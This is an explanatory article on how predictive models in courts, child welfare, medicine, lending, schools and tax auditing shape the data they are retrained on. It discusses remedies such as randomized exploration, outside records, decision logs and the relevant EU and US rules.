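The term (θ − z)²/2 penalizes forecasting error, and −z²/2 rewards outcomes far from zero. Developers who retrain treat the latest outcomes as fixed, so the reward doesn't affect their choice of θ. They set the next θ equal to the latest z.

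| Model (θ) | Outcome (z) | Forecasting error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (optimal) | 7.5 | 3.1 | −25 |
| 8 (starting point) | 6 | 2 | −16 |
| 6 (after one round) | 4.5 | 1.1 | −9 |
| 4.5 (after two rounds) | 3.4 | 0.6 | −5.1 |
| 0 (stable) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each round of retraining makes the forecast more accurate and the overall result worse. The ratio ρ from the convergence theorem is 0.75, so retraining is guaranteed to settle, but it settles on the worst permitted model. The bound on the distance does not help detect this, because it allows a gap of 15, while no permitted model is more than 10 away from zero.

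This loss is artificial, but real institutions also care about more than forecasting error. A child-welfare agency wants fewer injured children as well as accurate predictions of injury. Miller and colleagues also show that the problem is easier if ρ is below one half and the data meet a further condition. The performative risk is then bowl-shaped, so an institution that can estimate it can reach the optimum by adjusting its model step by step to lower the risk.

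### When the lowest error comes with the most harm

Even a performatively optimal model can be bad for people, because the performative risk usually measures only prediction error. The agency in the earlier example visits families only if the score they all share is above 50%, and its visits always prevent harm. With a score of exactly 50%, it visits nobody, every family comes to harm, and the squared error is 0.25. With a score of 51%, it visits everybody, no family comes to harm, and the squared error is 0.26. The score of 50% is therefore optimal, even though it leads to harm for every family.

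Error is also lower when outcomes are more predictable. An accurate forecast of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. In the example with two stable forecasts, the error is 0.09 at 10% and 0.24 at 40%, so the 10% forecast is optimal whether or not caseworkers are missing real neglect. If close watching led to findings in 95% of families, the error under close watching would be about 0.05, and the optimal model would flag everyone.

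### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Doctors sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can shorten patients' lives while a standard accuracy measure improves. In its hypothetical case, a cancer center has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to reduce overtreatment. The center's model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so the center stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited.

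Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind.

| Tumor | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 50 | 30 |

The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, yet the model's discrimination rises from 60% to 70%. Discrimination is the chance that the model scores a survivor above someone who died, counting ties as half. It rises because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, which makes survivors easier to identify.

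The formal result assumes that the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, that the model now splits patients into two groups and treats only one, and that the mix of patients hasn't changed. If the treatment helps both groups and goes to the one with the better predicted outcome, the model's discrimination can't fall. The policy is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone, because it takes a useful treatment away from the other group.

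Under the same three assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so the direction of the change in discrimination reveals whether the model helped.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
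| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The table wouldn't apply to Allegheny, where screeners investigated some families and dismissed others before they had the tool. The evidence for the effect is also theoretical, because van Amsterdam and colleagues used simulations rather than patient data. In those simulations, harmful models appeared even with ordinary treatment effects, and some raised discrimination by more than ten percentage points.

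Checking calibration would reveal that something had changed at the cancer center, since the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumors and only 30% of those patients survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then deploying it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment has no effect.

That analysis covers a single deployment, and retraining would remove this warning sign. The next model would predict 30% survival, the center would go on withholding radiotherapy, and the records would match the prediction. The model would then be calibrated and stable, with 20 extra deaths for every 200 patients. A different initial prediction wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose the center treats patients whose predicted survival is above 60%, and its first model had predicted 65% for fast-growing tumors. The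 center would have treated those patients and seen 50% survive. The retrained model would then have predicted 50%, and the center would have stopped treating them.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative case in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. These patients die without it, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital's data won't reflect the improvement because none of them receive it.

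Some of these patients would have died even on ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that these cases matter too, because even a prediction that changes only how a patient dies prevents doctors from learning whether it was right.

### Stereotypes that become true

The invented court's belief about group B was false, but an employer's belief about a group can be accurate and still cause the disadvantage it describes. The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury set out the classic model of this in 1993.

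In a simple version, two groups of workers are alike. In each, training costs $2,000 for 20% of people, $6,000 for 50% and $9,000 for 30%. A promotion is worth $10,000, and employers want to promote only trained workers. They can't observe training, but they can see a test result:

- Trained workers get a high score 25% of the time and a medium score 75% of the time.
- Untrained workers get a medium score 25% of the time and a low score 75% of the time.

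If employers believe that 70% of group A is trained, they will promote A's medium scorers, since 88% of them would be trained. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 25% to 100%. That increase is worth $7,500, so everyone who can train for $2,000 or $6,000 does so, and 70% of the group is trained.

If employers believe that only 20% of group B is trained, they will reject B's medium scorers, since only 43% of them would be trained. Training then raises a group B worker's chance of promotion from zero to 25%, which is worth $2,500. Only the 20% with the lowest costs train, so employers' belief about group B is correct too.

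A model that uses group membership and test scores to predict whether workers have trained would be accurate for both groups and would stay the same after retraining. Coate and Loury showed that quotas don't always solve the problem. In this example, employers promote 77.5% of group A. To promote the same share of group B, they would have to accept all its medium scorers and most of its low scorers. An untrained worker in B would then have a 72% chance of promotion, so training would be worth only about $2,800. The share of B workers who train would remain at 20%, and the stereotype would persist. In other versions of Coate and Loury's model, a quota does eliminate the stereotype.

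### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

An accurate score can also lead to harm when an institution uses it under a well-meant rule. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans change borrowers' credit scores. Repaying a loan raises the score and defaulting lowers it, so a borrower likely to default may be better off without the loan.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%. A bank that maximizes profit will therefore lend only to people whose scores would rise on average.

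Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, and a fairness rule requires the bank to lend to them at the same rate as to a richer group. The effect on the disadvantaged group depends on how high that rate is.

| Loans to the group | Chance of repayment among those added | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | +10.5 |
| 50 | 60% | +6 |
| 100 | 50% | −12.75 |

With 50 loans, the group still gains, but less than it would from a bank that pursued only profit. With 100 loans, it ends up worse off than with none. Another common rule requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay. This rule can also lower a group's scores, but Liu, Dean and colleagues find cases where it avoids a decline that equal overall lending rates would cause.

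The result isn't a general argument against fairness rules, because it relies on the bank having a stricter break-even point than its borrowers. That may not be true of a lender that can profit from risky loans through high interest. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, so it could understate the harm of exclusion. If the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, an error that selective labels can produce, the rules cause a decline in fewer situations. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) adds that the analysis assumes an exact relationship between loans and later scores, which a real bank may not know.

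### Predictions that look wrong because they helped

A model can also appear inaccurate because it helps patients. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure doesn't fall. An evaluator who compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model exaggerates risk, and more so when the treatment works well. A hospital might then abandon the model. Retraining it could also be dangerous, because treated patients would appear low-risk in the new training data, like the families an agency had helped.

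Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is a rare chance to study this question in a public institution. From 2012 to 2023, it gave the state's middle schools a score for each student's chance of graduating on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The state retrained the models every year on the five most recent groups of students with known outcomes. An eighth grader's outcome takes about five years to reach the training data, so even annual retraining gave the system few chances to learn from its own effects.

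*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 students. On-time graduation rates were nearly 97% for students labeled low risk, 83% for moderate risk and below 70% for high risk. The scores ranked students fairly well but consistently understated their chances of graduating. We would expect that pattern if schools had helped the students the system flagged.

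To test for such an effect, the researchers compared students just above and below the cutoffs between labels. Being labeled high risk rather than moderate risk raised a student's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6. The jump in graduation that Farina and Perdomo cite is therefore uncertain, though given this interval, the label itself probably did not reduce graduation by much among students near the cutoff.

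Help from schools probably can't account for most of the error in the scores. White students with an actual graduation rate of 80% had scores of around 35%, and non-white students with the same rate had scores of around 60%. An effect of five or even 12 points is much too small to explain the gaps between the scores and the graduation rate. The difference between the groups could also do harm, since a school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would put white students ahead of non-white students with the same risk.

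The weak result may reflect schools' resources more than prediction itself. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that the state didn't tell schools what to do about a high-risk score and didn't systematically record what help followed. The label could also harm students in ways that graduation rates don't measure. Kennise Perry, a former student who thought her schools had probably considered her high-risk, told The Markup, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023).

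Wisconsin might have been able to avoid labeling individual students. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues built a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size and local income. Of the 11% of students it rated most at risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for a model that also used personal records. Both groups' graduation rates had plenty of room to improve, so the researchers argue that choosing students by school would have worked about as well. But struggling students at successful schools would be less likely to get help.

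## How can an institution correct what it learns from its own decisions?

The hypothetical court that jails everyone in group B will keep its 35% estimate forever, although only 20% of the group would fail to appear if released. Robust retraining could correct the estimate if the court knew how much the two groups can differ. The urn model's discard rule can correct patrol records if officers visit every neighborhood at least occasionally. Other remedies apply more widely, but none deals with all three distortions.

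| Remedy | Missing outcomes | Outcomes the institution produces | Outcomes its action changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding some cases at random | Supplies them | Leaves them as they are | Measures the change, if the outcome is visible after either decision | Some people get a decision that the institution expects to be wrong |
| Using records from outside the institution | Supplies them, if the records cover everyone | Replaces them | Leaves them as they are | Loss of privacy, and few records of rare harms |
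| Freezing the model | Leaves the gaps | Keeps new ones out of the training data | Keeps new ones out of the training data | Forecasts go out of date |

### Releasing some defendants at random

The court could release a few members of group B by lottery. This is exploration, which means deciding some cases partly at random so that the institution can learn their outcomes. If p is the group's failure rate and n is the number of people released, the 95% margin of error is about

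1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

| Released at random | Fail to appear | Appear in court | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 11 percentage points |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.1 points |

The court releases anyone whose predicted failure rate is below 30%. After 50 random releases, its estimate for group B would typically be about 20%, with a range from 9% to 31%. After 100, the range would be 12% to 28%, and the court could start releasing the whole group. Exploration therefore takes few releases to discover a large error, but many more to discover a small one. If the true rate were 28%, the court would need about 1,900 random releases to be confident that it was below 30%.

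The 50 releases lead to 10 missed court dates, but they also keep out of jail 40 people who return to court. If there were 40 kinds of defendant that the court never releases, it would need 2,000 random releases to estimate each kind's rate of missed court dates to within 11 percentage points, unless a model could use data on one kind to predict another.

An institution cannot always avoid this cost by collecting more data under its usual cutoff. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a bank that made a profit if at least 70% of its loans were repaid. The bank first lent only to people above some credit score, then fitted a model to those loans and used it to choose its next customers. When the first cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule was essentially useless, even though each run drew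 on a pool of 10,000 applicants.

They also prove that a lender that starts out too strict can't reach the best rule if its updates never approve a kind of applicant it used to refuse. Some common learning methods work this way because they change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data. If everyone the lender approved has repaid, the rule has made no mistakes on that data, so the method leaves it unchanged.

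The way out is what Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. They prove that data from any such policy are enough, in principle, to find the best one. The chances don't have to be equal. In one version, the bank approves everyone at or above the cutoff, and approves people below it with a probability that falls with their score:

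probability of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the applicant's score relative to the cutoff. Someone at s = −2 has a 12% chance of a loan, and someone at s = −4 has a 2% chance. Nobody whom the model considers a good risk loses a loan to the lottery.

The bank then weights each loan by 1 divided by its probability of approval. Suppose it gains 0.3 units on a repaid loan and loses 0.7 on a default, and it approves 10% of 1,000 applicants whom it expects to be unprofitable. If 80 of the 100 borrowers repay, the bank gains 80 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.7 = 10 units. Each loan stands for ten applicants, so the bank can estimate that lending to all 1,000 would have gained about 100 units, even though it has never used that policy. If only 50 had repaid, the bank would have lost 20 units and learned that it was right to expect these applicants to be unprofitable.

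Kilbertus and colleagues also tested exploring policies on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom officials had scored with the COMPAS risk tool. Over 200 simulated rounds of decisions and retraining, a fixed cutoff did slightly better at first. After round 100, the exploring policies were ahead, even counting the losses from all earlier exploration. The exploring policies also released white and other defendants at more similar rates. But the simulation treated the Broward County records as the whole population, and the researchers acknowledge that those records probably have selective labels of their own.

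### Which decisions can an institution fairly randomize?

Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by coin flip and call for a broader debate about the ethics of random decisions in criminal justice. Whether such decisions are acceptable depends largely on which decision reveals the outcome.

In bail decisions, a court learns how a defendant would behave if released only by releasing them. It therefore has no reason to jail anyone at random, and it can limit a lottery to freeing people who would otherwise be in jail. The defendants in the lottery can only gain, while the risk falls on other people, such as the victims of any new crimes. A court could reduce that risk by leaving out defendants charged with serious violence, but then it would learn nothing about them.

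In New York, defendants with identical files can already get different treatment, because their chance of release depends on which judge is working that day. Some people will object that an official lottery would also treat such defendants differently, but the differences would at least be open and the odds on record.

Random selection is harder to justify in child welfare, because revealing the label requires an intrusive investigation. A lottery would send investigators to families that look safe, and some of those families might lose a child by mistake. But it could still involve fewer investigations of low-risk families than past practice did. Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports. A county that investigated a random 5% of such reports and dismissed most of the others would visit far fewer of these families.

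The opposite lottery, dismissing some high-scoring reports at random, would show what happens to such families without an investigation. Coston and colleagues argue that a screener needs to know this risk. But the lottery would leave children in apparent danger in order to collect data. It seems defensible only when an agency has too few investigators to visit every such family promptly and could choose by lottery which families wait.

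In some cases neither direction is acceptable, or the law forbids both. Pennsylvania requires an investigation of every report of abuse or severe neglect. An institution can still randomize the information its officials get, as Dane County's court and the Colorado child-welfare trial did with their scores, and leave every decision to the officials. This can show whether the score helps, but it won't supply labels for people whom every official would treat the same way.

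Institutions can also limit random decisions to people close to the cutoff. If a court releases people with a predicted risk of 29% and jails those at 31%, it loses little by deciding at random for people between 30% and 35%. It would learn nothing directly about people at 60%, but if the first group did better than expected, the court could raise the cutoff and test the next group.

### How random tax audits supply unselected labels

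The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already explores on a large scale. Like a child-welfare agency, it sees the outcome only when it steps in, since it has to audit people to learn how much tax they failed to report. It mostly audits returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program also picks about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups defined by income and tax credits, and examines each one almost line by line.

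According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the IRS uses these research audits to train a major scoring system that helps choose whom to audit, and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. It uses the results of targeted audits for neither purpose. The scoring system therefore isn't trained on cases it selected itself, and the IRS gets labels for people it would never have suspected.

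Random audits also let researchers test audit rules that the agency has never used. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly 72,000 random audits, along with about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from people's names and neighborhoods. They found that Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as others to be audited.

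Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-income workers. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues took the randomly audited EITC returns, for which they knew the true underreporting. They simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of them to audit, the same share that the IRS audits.

| How the audits are chosen | Audit rate, Black EITC claimants | Audit rate, other EITC claimants |
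|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest true underreporting of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest true overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The gap reverses when the aim is to find all unpaid tax rather than overclaimed credits. The EITC claimants who owe the most tend to hide business income, and they are disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children a person may claim lead to larger credit overclaims and appear to be more common on Black claimants' returns. The IRS keeps the details of its selection methods confidential, so the simulations stand in for them. But the last row comes close to the actual rates, and government documents describe the main EITC audit program as a search for people who don't qualify for their credits.

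The unselected labels revealed this problem but couldn't solve it, because the IRS still has to choose what its model should predict. Pursuing all unpaid tax would find more money, but each audit would cost more, because checking business income takes more work than checking by mail whether someone can claim a child.

Even a line-by-line research audit misses some evasion, especially among people with very high incomes. Research audits also burden honest taxpayers, and Henderson and colleagues report that the IRS has been conducting fewer of them and is under pressure to cut the number further.

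### Getting more from each random audit

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure the tax gap. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works like this:

1. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method sorts returns into bins with similar predictions.
3. It draws a bin at random, with better odds for bins with higher predictions, and then picks a return from that bin at random.
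4. After the audits, it weights each result by 1 divided by that return's chance of selection. This gives an estimate for all taxpayers that is right on average.

The test used research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, a method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, and it received the results a year late. The table shows how much tax each method recovered and how well it estimated the average unpaid tax per return.

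| Method | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with 10% of audits random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

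Adaptive Bin Sampling recovered more than three times as much as random audits and almost as much as pure targeting, with very little bias. Henderson and colleagues consider it the best fit for an agency that must publish unbiased figures. But its estimates vary widely. Counting both bias and spread, they were typically off by about 25%, compared with about 10% for the method with 10% random audits. At this scale, an agency that only wanted to be close to the truth would do better with that method. The argument for Adaptive Bin Sampling is stronger with more audits, because they reduce the spread but don't necessarily reduce a model's bias.

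Pure targeting recovered the most money, which is surprising given the earlier examples of greedy learners getting stuck. The tax returns changed every year, and the model's errors led to audits of a varied group of people, so targeting produced some unplanned exploration. Every method also began with two years of random audits. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection might explore too little in a larger population. Their result suggests that a trap like group B's is less likely when a model starts from unselected data and its cases keep changing.

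### Records that the institution doesn't control

Some institutions can find labels without changing any decision. Records of hospital injuries served as a check on Allegheny's scores, and surveys of victims can reveal crimes that nobody reported to the police. These sources are most useful if they cover people regardless of what the institution decided about them, and if the people who collect the data don't see the score.

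Outside records can't show what would have happened under a different decision. If an investigation prevents an injury, the hospital has no injury to record. The Colorado trial avoided this problem by using hospital records and randomly choosing which teams saw the score.

Hospital records have practical drawbacks. To use them, a county has to link families' medical files to their child-welfare files, which many parents would find alarming. The records also miss much neglect. Serious injuries are rare, so a small county would wait years for enough of them to train a model. Outside records are therefore better for testing a model than for training one.

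### Keeping a record of each decision's odds

The weights in the bank example and in Adaptive Bin Sampling work only if the institution knows the probability of each decision. The easiest way is to record that probability when it makes the decision, along with the model version, the score the official saw, any default decision, and whether the official overrode it.

Suppose a child-welfare agency picks 100 of 1,000 low-scoring reports by lottery to investigate, and 20 of those investigations would lead to a removal. Supervisors cancel visits to the 50 families that sound least worrying, and the other 50 visits lead to 18 removals. An analyst who doesn't know about the cancellations will conclude that 36% of low-scoring reports would lead to a removal, when the true figure is 20%. With a full log, the analyst would know that 50 outcomes are missing and that the rate among the 100 is somewhere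 between 18% and 68%. That range is wide, but it contains the true rate, and the agency would learn from the log that the overrides had spoiled its lottery.

Keeping a log takes little effort compared with the other remedies, and any institution that retrains could do it. A log would also have shown whether the third version of Allegheny's tool was trained on cases that earlier versions influenced. But where a court jails everyone above a cutoff, a log can't create overlap between the people jailed and the people released.

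### Simulating the loop before deployment

FairSense, which She and colleagues applied to patrol software in Bogotá, is meant to be used before a system is built. Developers list the choices they can make, such as the type of model or the cutoff for a loan, and the facts they don't control, such as how far a default lowers a borrower's credit score. They also choose a measure of fairness. The program simulates each combination many times, because chance alone can lead the same system to different outcomes. It then ranks the choices and facts by how much they affect fairness in the long run.

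In their lending example, defaults lower borrowers' credit scores, as in the earlier model of a bank under a fairness rule. Refusals can lower scores too, because rejected applicants may apply elsewhere, and each new application can reduce their scores slightly.

Developers who don't know exactly how much a refusal lowers a score can simulate a range of values. If the results depend heavily on this number, they know to measure it after launch. Simulation is therefore a good way to decide what to monitor, but it is much less reliable as a forecast because it includes only the effects that its developers thought of. The patrol simulations show how much the results can depend on one assumption, such as how many crimes an officer finds.

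### Leaving the model alone

A model that is never retrained can't learn from the data it influences, but its forecasts will go out of date. After a reform, they can become what the researchers Logan Koepke and David Robinson call "zombie predictions", which are forecasts of risks that the reform has already reduced.

Kentucky's bail tool rates people without a permanent address as high-risk on the assumption that they will miss court, according to The Intercept (2020). Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Kentucky site of the Bail Project, a charity, said that her homeless clients do return to court when the organization helps them. A model trained on people who had no such help would overestimate the risk for those who get it, and Kentucky's tool may be an example.

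Retraining removes a zombie prediction only for people the court still releases. Suppose 20% of defendants with a certain file used to miss court, and text-message reminders would cut that to 12%. If the court jails people whose predicted risk is above 30%, it will keep releasing these defendants, and a retrained model will soon learn the new rate. If the cutoff is 15%, the court will release none of them, so even a model retrained every night will still predict 20%. A court that introduces reminders therefore needs to release some of these defendants to find out whether the reminders work.

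A middle course is to retrain only on cases that the tool didn't influence, as the IRS does with its research audits. A county could withhold the score from screeners in a random 10% of cases and train the next version on those. The labels would still be selective, because the screeners would still choose whom to investigate, but the old model wouldn't influence their choices. But a tenth of the cases would lose whatever benefit the score brings, and the county would have only a tenth of the data. For a rare outcome like removal, that might mean waiting many years between versions.

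Freezing a model makes the most sense when its influence on the data is strong and the world around it changes slowly. After a major reform, an old model is probably worse than one retrained on imperfect new data.

### Doing without the tool

Some critics think institutions should give up these tools instead of repairing them, in part because they consider the predictions too weak to justify jailing anyone. The Appeal's *How a tool to help judges may be leading them astray* reports that in Cook County, Illinois, 1% of people whom the Public Safety Assessment flagged for violence were rearrested for a violent crime, compared with 0.5% of those it did not flag. At that rate, a judge who jailed everyone with the flag would jail 99 people who would not have been rearrested for a violent crime for every one who would.

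The 1% may be too low because of selective labels, if judges detained the most dangerous people with the flag. But even if the true rate were five times as high, 95% of the people with the flag would not have been rearrested for violence. The critics' conclusion holds for any policy that jails people on this flag alone.

Another argument is that even a perfectly retrained model would not remove the prejudice of the person reading its score. Megan Stevenson, who has studied sentencing, told The Intercept that judges treated a "moderate" score as a sign of low risk when the defendant was white and of higher risk when the defendant was Black.

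A more basic objection is that the debate about accuracy takes for granted that courts should jail people for what they might do, and that agencies should ration help by risk instead of providing more of it. Liu and colleagues note that a predictive tool can make cost-cutting look legitimate, and that an organization might serve its goals better by adding resources than by improving how it shares out scarce ones.

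The main reply is that officials have to decide somehow, and their judgment has the same gaps because a judge's experience is also a set of selective labels. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organization would do without a model, such as relying on a judge's discretion or a list of priority categories. One study they cite found that the categories for housing vouchers mixed health needs and local ties with old ideas about who deserves help.

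A tool's errors matter only in comparison with the errors of whatever would replace it, and the results of that comparison have varied. A simulated algorithm easily outperformed judges in New York, but judges in Dane County did better than the tool's recommendations. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention has fallen by 67% in New Jersey since the state adopted algorithmic assessments in 2017, but they warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from that of the accompanying reforms. California's voters rejected a similar plan, Proposition 25, after advocacy groups raised concerns about inaccuracy and bias.

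Officials make different mistakes from one another. Disagreements among New York's judges and Allegheny's screeners produced labels that would not exist if every official had followed the same score. Replacing human judgment with a uniform rule can therefore make decisions fairer but also make their errors harder to notice. An institution that isn't willing to explore and has no outside records has good reason to leave its officials free to disagree with the tool.

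### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for future operations, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops.

This duty doesn't yet apply to the systems in this area, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duty. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the rules for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists law enforcement, employment, education and credit assessment among the affected uses.

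The rule also doesn't specify how developers should detect a loop or how much random sampling they need. Patrol software that refits every night clearly continues to learn, but a county that rebuilds its model every few years could argue that each version is a fixed system, although the loop between versions works the same way. And if a model goes into use with an error like the one about group B, the error could persist without any further learning.

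A separate ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to the amended timetable reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Article 5(1)(d) of the Act prohibits using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. It makes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The ban concerns predictions about people, so it doesn't cover software like PredPol that ranks places. The word "solely" also allows tools that take other facts into account.

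American duties are more scattered. A California law from 2019, SB 36, requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk assessment tools at least once every three years. This validation is useful, but an agency can do it with data on released defendants alone, and the result may then show only that the tool works for people judges were willing to release.

Henderson and colleagues explain that 2018 guidelines from the federal Office of Management and Budget called for "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments, with a margin of error of at most three percentage points. Guidelines issued in 2021 gave agencies more discretion. These rules aren't about algorithms, but an agency can't easily meet the 2018 standard using only the cases it found suspicious. It needs some cases chosen at random, which it also needs to find out where its model is wrong.
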